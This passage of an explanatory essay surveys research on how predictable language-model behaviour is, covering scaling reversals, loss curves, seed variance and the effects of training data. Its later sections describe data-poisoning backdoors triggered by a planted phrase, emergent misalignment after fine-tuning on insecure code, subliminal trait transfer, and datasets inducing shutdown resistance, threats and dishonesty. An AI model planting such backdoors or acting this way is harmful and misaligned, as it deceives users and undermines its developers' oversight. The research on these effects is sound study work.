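In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. In another, the model had to judge whether a bet was worth making. The prompt included examples of good bets that had won and bad bets that had lost, followed by a good bet that had lost or a bad bet that had won. Larger models were more likely to judge this last bet by its outcome.

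McKenzie and colleagues suggest that patterns from the training text outweigh the prompt's instructions in the first task, and that the examples in the second are correct but misleading. They trace other cases to models imitating undesirable patterns in their training text or doing an easier task that resembles the one they were given.

On several of the winning tasks, scores for a later family of models, Google's PaLM, fell at first as size increased but rose again at the largest sizes. But GPT-4 still corrected the spelling in an example from the copying task. On a task that tested whether models would ignore instructions hidden in their input, performance improved with model size at first and then got worse.

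A score that falls steadily is still easy to forecast, just as Zhou and colleagues' complaint sorter was predictable even though it always chose the wrong department. Reversals make forecasting harder, because even the direction of a trend may not continue. But they don't show that data was responsible, because McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger if it used more training computation, which can come from more parameters or more text.

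### Predicting scores from loss

More recent work suggests that the amount of training data and its content have different effects. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to compare each model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from models trained on the same corpus fell close to a single curve. This held across model sizes, amounts of training and even quite different network designs. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly.

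If a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly on text from the same corpus reach the same loss, they should do about equally well on the test questions. More text from that corpus moves a model further along the same curve relating loss to test performance, so on this evidence, adding it doesn't make performance less predictable. Text with different content can put the model on another curve, in which case earlier results can be poor predictors of its performance.

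Mayilvahanan and colleagues, however, measured loss on the correct answers, not how many questions the models got right. One of their models never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on those questions followed the curve as closely as it did on other questions. So a developer couldn't use such a curve to predict when the model would start choosing correct answers.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on this result. They state that loss tracks capability if the pretraining data stay fixed, but not if the data change. They also measured accuracy on several easy tasks and found that two network designs followed the same trend. This helps a developer choose between designs, since the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach the corresponding skills. But the developer still can't predict what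 those skills will be.

The relationship between loss and task performance is also imperfect. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. This fits with Reizinger and colleagues' argument that loss doesn't determine everything a model does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift task scores a lot without any change in pretraining computation. A forecast based on pretraining may therefore not apply to the product people use.

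Some apparent unpredictability comes from poor experiments. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, which were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive, so in this respect scale made the outcome of training easier to predict. But when they repeated the fit with separate sets of runs, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart when extended to much larger models.

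Another approach is to train a model to do the forecasting. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on records of 144 training runs. The network takes task scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating average loss to task score, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. Token probabilities help because two models can have the same average loss but predict different parts of the text poorly.

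Hu and colleagues also had the network give a range for each score that should contain the true value 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 77.6% of the time, so the network estimated its own uncertainty fairly well. The accuracy of its predicted scores varied between tasks. On a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the average error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for always guessing the task's average score. On yes-or-no questions, the error was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from guessing the average.

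This is a real improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model being forecast solves its tasks. But the network needs the first fifth of the training run, so a developer can't use it before spending any money on training. It also predicts scores on tests that someone has already chosen and run, so it wouldn't have predicted the abilities that people noticed only after GPT-3 was trained.

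### What one run per size leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can usually train their largest models only once. A graph of task scores against size therefore often has a single run behind each point, and nobody knows how much a second run would have differed. Suppose chance differences between runs give a task score a standard deviation of about 3 points. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a rise from 52% to 55% between neighbouring sizes would be weak evidence that the larger model is better.

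Large gaps between model sizes are another limitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, they had access to four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. If a skill appears in that gap, the graph would look the same whether the skill developed gradually or suddenly.

Such comparisons also rarely isolate the effect of data. Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, differ in both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The comparisons also usually report average scores, which can hide differences in where models fail, as happened with the six self-driving systems.

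GPT-3's jump to 80% on three-digit addition is far too large to dismiss as ordinary noise between runs. But chance could matter a lot for smaller jumps and for the exact model size at which a skill appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on an addition task, results from different random seeds fell into separate clusters even without all-or-nothing scoring.

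## Training the same model many times

Researchers can find out how much chance affects a result by training the same model many times, changing only the random seed. Knowing the data, model size and settings is enough to predict how the next model will behave only if the finished models behave alike.

If a share p of the runs learn a skill and the rest don't, the next run's unpredictability on Zhou and colleagues' measure is p × (1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when half of the runs succeed.

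### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues used this design to look for underspecification in real systems. In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies classified 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points, or about 55 images in a test of 50,000. The 50 networks are interchangeable by the usual standard.

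The researchers then ran stress tests, which check behaviour under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. When they corrupted the photographs, for example by pixelating them, the scores varied far more from copy to copy. The spread persisted in BiT, a family of image models trained on many more photographs. The theory predicts this if the extra photographs contain little information about how to handle corrupted ones.

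D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Versions that did about equally well on the ordinary test differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, so a hospital with that camera could get better or worse results depending on which version it used.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

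Much of the dispute over whether skills appear suddenly rests on graphs with one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size. For addition, they used 200 seeds per size, training the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size, training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and testing on sequences of 60.

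At many sizes, the addition models fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the models got wider or deeper, the share of runs that scored above 20% generally rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a single size.

A made-up example shows why this matters for the usual graphs. Suppose the share of runs that succeed rises steadily over three model sizes, from 30% to 45% to 60%. A developer who trains a single model at each size has a 23% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like a skill that suddenly appears at the third size. There is also a 17% chance that the smallest model succeeds and the next one fails, which makes it look as if the extra size destroyed the skill.

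On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could get a graph with either a sharp jump or a steady climb just by choosing the seed. They also found inverse scaling on this task. As the models got wider, the average score fell for a while before it recovered, because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. The same cause could explain some of the reversals that other researchers have seen in large models, but one run per size isn't enough to tell.

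Performance did change suddenly among the smallest models. Models with a single layer never counted past the lengths they were trained on, however wide they were, though they were almost perfect at those lengths. When depth was varied, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which success became the usual outcome. A developer who trained one small model and saw it fail could wrongly conclude that models of that size can't learn the task.

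These scores count an answer only if every token is right, and Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that such scoring can create jumps. So Zhao and colleagues also measured each model's highest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over the test problems, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The addition models still formed two groups. In counting, the failing group was more spread out but still visible where the split in accuracy was strongest. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the two groups.

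### What more relevant data does to the split

Zhao and colleagues also varied the data. Training a large language model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters, and reset its last layers to random values. They then trained the whole model further on different mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture.

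When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. Guessing would have given 25%, but these models didn't answer in the required form. At 10% the models split, with one group still near 0% and another at 25% or better. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

Enough relevant data made the outcome more predictable, but predictability didn't rise steadily. A forecaster could have done well by predicting failure at 5% and success above 20%. Going from 5% to 10% made the outcome harder to predict, which is probably the best support that repeated training gives to the claim that more data makes models less predictable. But adding still more data of the same kind removed the effect.

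The success was modest, since the model mostly just answered in the right form, and the researchers didn't expect to restore its full ability. They also changed the share of exam questions in the mixture, which altered its content as well as the number of relevant examples. The experiment gives no evidence that extra news text would have helped.

Using a larger model had a similar effect. With 10% exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about three times as many parameters, consistently scored around 25% or better. However, it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so size may not be the only cause. Its loss on the exam still fell into separate groups that were not visible in the accuracy scores.

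In a test of grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can bark will sleep" should become "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" But in all the training questions the main auxiliary was also the first one, so a model could do equally well by always moving the first. The data also included statements for the model to copy, and the researchers varied how many of these had a nested structure, because nested statements favour the correct rule.

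When 10% of the statements were nested, some of the 80 runs learned the correct rule and others learned the wrong one. Both outcomes still occurred when all of the statements were nested. The researchers suspect that the nested statements weren't varied enough, in which case adding more of them would not have helped.

The larger models also split more here. With 90% nested statements, three-layer models clustered around 70% correct on sentences where the two rules disagree, while most six-layer models got 100% and some got 0%. A six-layer model's score is harder to forecast before training, but a few test sentences are enough to tell which rule the trained model follows. A model that is right 70% of the time follows neither rule consistently.

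Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found the same kind of split with strings of brackets. Two rules could determine whether a string was valid. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. All one million training examples fitted both rules or neither, and all 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like these. But on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers in the wrong order, some models applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group used only the first bracket.

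Li and colleagues varied the number of layers and other settings as well as the seeds. One-layer models never learned nesting, whereas models with two or three layers could learn either rule. Someone who knew the settings could therefore rule out some outcomes before training, which they could not do from the million examples alone.

### Do runs agree more as they see more text?

Fuller evidence about language models comes from Pythia, a family of openly available models all trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) brought the number of seeds to ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were generally steady across seeds. In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss spiked during training and scores dropped.

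Average scores were steady, but the models often gave different answers to the same question. Cohen's κ, which compares individual answers, is 1 if two models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On four-choice questions where chance agreement is 25%, that means the same answer about 62% of the time. Someone who had studied one of these models closely would therefore have predicted another's answers only moderately well, even if the two had almost the same score. These models are weak, though, and two very accurate models could disagree on far fewer questions.

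Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed this disagreement through training, using five of the ten seeds. They measured how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are, with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly.

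An untrained model gives every token almost the same probability, so the runs began close together. They became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, or roughly 0.5 to 4 billion tokens, they started to use context and moved sharply apart. After that, runs of the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. Loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even while they moved apart.

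These runs bear on the effect of volume because each training step adds text from the same collection. As training continued, the runs became more alike, then less alike and then, in large enough models, more alike again. They came to agree well on frequent words, but on rare words they ended further apart than they started. That fits the parcel example, where having more of the unusual parcels helped. But the learning rate also changes during training, so the amount of text isn't the only difference between an early and a late checkpoint. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning rate's rise in the early steps may have affected the pattern they saw.

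### What changes when a skill appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same Pythia runs to study when models acquire a skill. In one task, the prompt gives a sequence of numbers and then repeats it without the last number, which the model has to supply. All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters eventually learned to do this, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at quite different points in training.

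The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The researchers linked these jumps to attention, the mechanism in a transformer that sets how much information each token receives from the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately. Around the jump, some heads stopped drawing almost evenly on the whole prompt and developed a recognisable pattern. In the repetition task, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy.

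To check that these patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the checkpoint after the jump. Replacing the patterns in the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, even though the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. The earlier model could apparently already do almost everything the task required except produce the right attention patterns.

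The researchers could also make the patterns easier or harder to find. In an artificial task where each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, short rows were fairly easy to learn. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, learning began almost at once. So some features of a task, such as a long input with only a few relevant parts, may help predict that models will learn it late and suddenly.

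The jumps appear in results from one prompt per task. Performance can jump at different times on different prompts for the same task, so an average over many prompts should rise more gradually. Baherwani and colleagues favour a similar explanation for smooth scaling laws, in which many small, sudden gains add up to a steady fall in loss. On this account, further training on the same text makes a model more likely to have a given skill by the end, even if nobody can predict when the skill will appear.

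### How far this carries to larger models

Most of these experiments involve small models and simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more complex skills. The Qwen experiment comes closest to a modern language model, but it didn't repeat the full training. All 80 versions kept most of the parameters of the same finished model, so they shared nearly everything it had learned. Full training runs with different seeds could vary more, or in other ways.

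Results from other training runs are mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether brief training on artificial data helps a model learn language afterwards. It reports similar average scores from three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5). But on a grammar test, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have made the method look either harmful or helpful.

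Even average loss can depend on luck. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of a language model with an ordinary training recipe. Five ended with a perplexity (a measure derived from loss, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three with 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Part of the reason may be that each step used only 16 pieces of text, since small batches make training noisier.

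Results also vary in later stages of training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points) over five fine-tuning runs on COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), where models learn from rewards, the model learned to solve a range of equations in only six of eight runs, even after a change meant to prevent failures. In runs that stalled, it mostly solved the easiest kind.

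Cost is the main obstacle to answering this question for the largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of it, and GPT-3 has over 400 times as many. They mention another team that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but those checkpoints aren't public. A small number of runs can also miss rare results. If one run in 20 goes badly wrong, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such case, and three runs have an 86% chance.

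## Changing what is in the training data

Repeated training runs show how much models differ when the data stay the same. To find out what the data contribute, researchers change part of the data, keep the rest of the training the same and compare the results. Even a tiny change can have a large effect.

### A few hundred documents among millions

An attacker could slip a few documents into the text that a developer collects from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger collection would weaken the effect of such documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, called a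 trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on.

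Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from that of model size by training their two smaller model sizes on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount and double. The attack worked about equally well each time. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the total.

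Average loss would barely reflect this. Even an enormous change of 10 in the loss on the planted tokens would change the average over 260 billion tokens by only about 0.000016. A developer could forecast the average loss perfectly without knowing the backdoor was there, but the person who planted it could predict the model's response to the phrase very well.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger training sets also give an attacker more places to plant documents. So more data can make a model's behaviour harder for its developer to foresee if the extra data come from sources the developer doesn't control.

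The effect can fade with further training. Souly and colleagues also gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once this worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the planted text. They didn't test whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, and behaviours more complicated than gibberish might take more documents. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can matter, but the planted documents were designed to have an effect, so it doesn't show how often 250 ordinary documents would have one.

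### Why nobody can read it all

Reading all the training text beforehand as a precaution would take one person about 6,500 years, even for this model, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3. At a common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, its 260 billion tokens are roughly 195 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 13 million hours to read them, and the estimate assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

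Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. If every document were as long as the planted ones, the training data would contain about 155 million documents. Reading 100,000 of them would take a person over four years and give about a 15% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 planted documents.

Software can search all of the training data and easily find a phrase that someone already suspects, but a person still has to decide what to search for. Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for a person to read in full, yet people can still fail to foresee how training on them will change a model.

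### Narrow data, broad effects

A side effect of training data is a change in a model's behaviour on subjects the data don't cover. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example by accident. Betley's team fine-tuned language models on answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in these answers had security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The fine-tuned models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

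Later experiments produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can produce it.

To measure the effect, researchers typically ask a model eight open-ended questions many times each and have another language model score the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each question and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the share of answers counted as misaligned shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the threshold changes. This measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

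A popular explanation for why flawed code makes a model give harmful advice is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. A malicious character might write code with hidden flaws, so training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate that character, whatever the task. In support of this, researchers have found patterns inside the models that look like a "misaligned persona", and strengthening or weakening these patterns can change how badly a model behaves.

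Li and colleagues dispute this. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training and test prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. They used these to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

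A model that was only told to act evil showed no such pattern, so fine-tuning seems to do something other than switch on an evil character. Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell in every case they tested, by 52.5% on average.

They also tested whether all these models share one internal direction for misalignment. They extracted the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, but it should have become less misaligned if the two models shared a direction.

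Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is predictable before training. They are partly right, since the distances can be used to predict which prompts a harmful dataset will affect most. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. But distance alone doesn't show whether a dataset is harmful. A set of secure code could lie just as close to the same prompts and do no damage. The −0.73 correlation also describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at whichever layer of the network gave the strongest correlation, so single answers are harder to predict than these averages.

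The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes it only in versions specialised for programming.

The length of training answers can also affect whether a model can be misaligned again after it seems to recover. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice and then fine-tuned the misaligned model on safe advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and further risky advice didn't misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model. The meaning of the advice was therefore not enough to predict the model's behaviour.

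### Old birds and hidden owls

Insecure code and bad medical advice are recognisably bad, but Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned models on data that were only out of date: 208 bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that nobody uses any more. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then took on a broad 19th-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in models whose parameters are public.

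This looks like underspecification, because the 208 names fit both a rule to use old names for birds and a rule to answer as if it were the 19th century. A person who recognised the names might have thought of the second rule, but would still have had to guess which models would learn it.

Subliminal learning is stranger, because a person reading the data would see no sign of the trait it passes on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too.

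One group of researchers traced the effect to the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. An early explanation from other researchers was that some number tokens are linked to animal tokens, so making a number more likely also makes the animal more likely. But the effect persisted when the group trained only on tokens without such links.

Blank and colleagues explain how the preference reaches the student. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to write those numbers acquires a similar vector, along with the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect on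 the student disappeared.

This account also helps to predict which preferences will spread. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals in three models. In one model, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never produced a preference for that animal, and none of the four preferences passed to a student. The prediction wasn't perfect. The vector for peacocks worked well, but the student picked up the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found several strong predictors of transfer between copies of the same model, although they overlap.

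Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to different models representing the same concept differently. In their experiments, it appeared only with low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting how the parameters can change, and not when they adjusted all the parameters.

A student can also pick up traits without copying the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) report that traits passed to a student through the scores a judge model gave the student's own answers. This happened for some pairs of traits and not others.

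Someone trying to predict a model's behaviour would learn more from a record of which model wrote the lists, and under what instructions, than from the lists themselves, and reading the lists more carefully wouldn't help.

### When harmless data strengthen an effect

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to dilute a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data strengthened one.

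The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction to answer in German. The new student model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

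Longer training can't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the original 5,000 lists had no effect. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists, without any clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose resembles the algebra of the parcel sorter. Let the model's tendency to speak German be

score = a × task + b × Michael

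where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and "Michael" is 1 if it contains the name. All of Michael's lists have both features, so training on them alone pushes a + b towards 1 without settling how to divide it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training tends to credit the task. Suppose it ends with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. If Michael then asks for a short story, the task feature is 0 and the score is only 0.1.

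The clean lists include the task but not Michael, and they come from a model that wasn't told to speak German. Training on them pushes a towards 0. Since a + b still has to be close to 1, b rises towards 1, and the trained model responds in German when Michael asks for a story.

The same thing happened with the bird names. After training on 600 old names, all given in reply to Michael, at most 10% of later answers to Michael had a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 modern bird names, given in reply to other people, raised this to 72% in one model and 77% in another. The effect also appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models.

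Changing the mix of training data can also change how often a model gives misaligned answers. Developers sometimes pair examples of cheating with an instruction that asks for cheating, in the hope that the model won't cheat without the instruction. When Clarke and colleagues trained only on such examples, 6.7% of answers under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction hardly changed.

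Of all the experiments on content, this one most strongly supports the claim that more data makes a model less predictable. The extra data were harmless, yet they produced a behaviour that few people would have expected. Clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated examples weakened the trait. One model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to speak German even without clean data when it was trained on 100,000 of Michael's lists. In practice, testing a dataset on its own may not reveal how it will affect a model when mixed with other data.

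### Rewards that favour one behaviour

When developers use rewards in post-training, they can reward only the tasks they have collected, and they hope the improvement will carry over to others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model whose improvement does not carry over in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

They put the label A or B in front of each question in a multiple-choice set. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, and rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A.

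Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, averaged over five seeds. On questions labelled B, which were identical apart from the label, it fell from 40% to zero because the model now answered as Alice every time.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let w be the share of answers that a character gives and r its average reward. Each character also has an adjustable number that determines its share. Barzdukas and colleagues' model implies that training changes this number at the rate

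w × (r − average reward of the whole mixture)

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5, and Alice is right 60% of the time on questions labelled A while Bob always refuses. The average reward is 0.3 and Alice's is 0.3 above it, so her share rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Her share keeps rising toward 1. Her refusals on the other questions don't lower her reward, because those questions never come up in training.

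Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction artificial and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. But they got the same pattern when the two sets contained different kinds of questions instead of different labels. In another version, which used dated questions, training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it did poorly on 2026 and 2027.

A developer who tested this model only on questions labelled A would see steady progress, and more training questions of that kind would not reveal the problem. But someone who knew about the earlier fine-tuning on Alice and Bob could have predicted the collapse from that history, without running the experiment.

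### Varied data and general rules

Changing the data can also make a model more dependable. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch to continue simple patterns. For example, a model given "cat dog dog" and then "sun tree" should answer "tree", because the first three words follow the pattern ABB. If the first three words were "cat dog cat", which follows the pattern ABA, the answer would be "sun". The actual experiments used arbitrary tokens.

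A model could solve this by learning the general rule or heuristics for particular tokens. To tell which, Li and Webb changed the model's activations at the third token. They replaced the part that represents one pattern with the part that represents the other, and left the tokens unchanged. If the model uses a general representation of the pattern, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched.

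| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Share of tokens that always fill the same role (A or B) | 100% | about 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Number of patterns, using 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Adding distinct examples adds more data of the same kind, so here more data led models to learn the general rule. This should make their behaviour easier to predict, because a forecaster who knows the rule can apply it to combinations of tokens the model has never seen.

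However, a large amount of training data wasn't enough by itself. When Li and Webb tied tokens to fixed roles, they still trained each model on five million examples, and the models did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But models trained with only 100 different tokens, each tied to one role, failed when the researchers swapped the roles. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed the same test.

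This fits the grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who suspected that their nested statements weren't varied enough to teach every model the correct rule. But longer training can sometimes make up for a lack of variety. Li and Webb's models with small vocabularies first used token statistics, then developed the general mechanism long after their accuracy had levelled off.

A network without attention showed the same dependence on variety, so the transformer's design doesn't explain the result. Li and Webb caution that they used small models and controlled tasks, and that it is unclear how this works in large models with mixed data and post-training. The variety also has to be of the right kind. The modern bird names added variety to Clarke and colleagues' data, and the models learned from it to connect the 19th century with Michael.

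### Forecasting side effects from the data

If the content of the data matters this much, developers would like to be able to predict a dataset's effects by inspecting it. Until recently, nobody could test this skill properly, because researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. Most came from experiments, but some came from real products, such as the business-skills data that increased dishonesty in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

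Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for datasets with unexpected effects. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and speaking as if in the 19th century. Their programs searched for sets of about 150 questions and answers that would bring out one of these behaviours in a small model fine-tuned on them. Their main search methods also favoured datasets that looked like ordinary post-training data and whose effects other models couldn't predict. The search produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 of them still increased the target behaviour when a stronger model judged the results. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

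The researchers then asked people to forecast the effects of 64 of these datasets. The participants, all machine-learning researchers, each read examples from several datasets and predicted one of the eight behaviours for each dataset. In 63% of trials, the 21 who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets cause several of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right in 86%.

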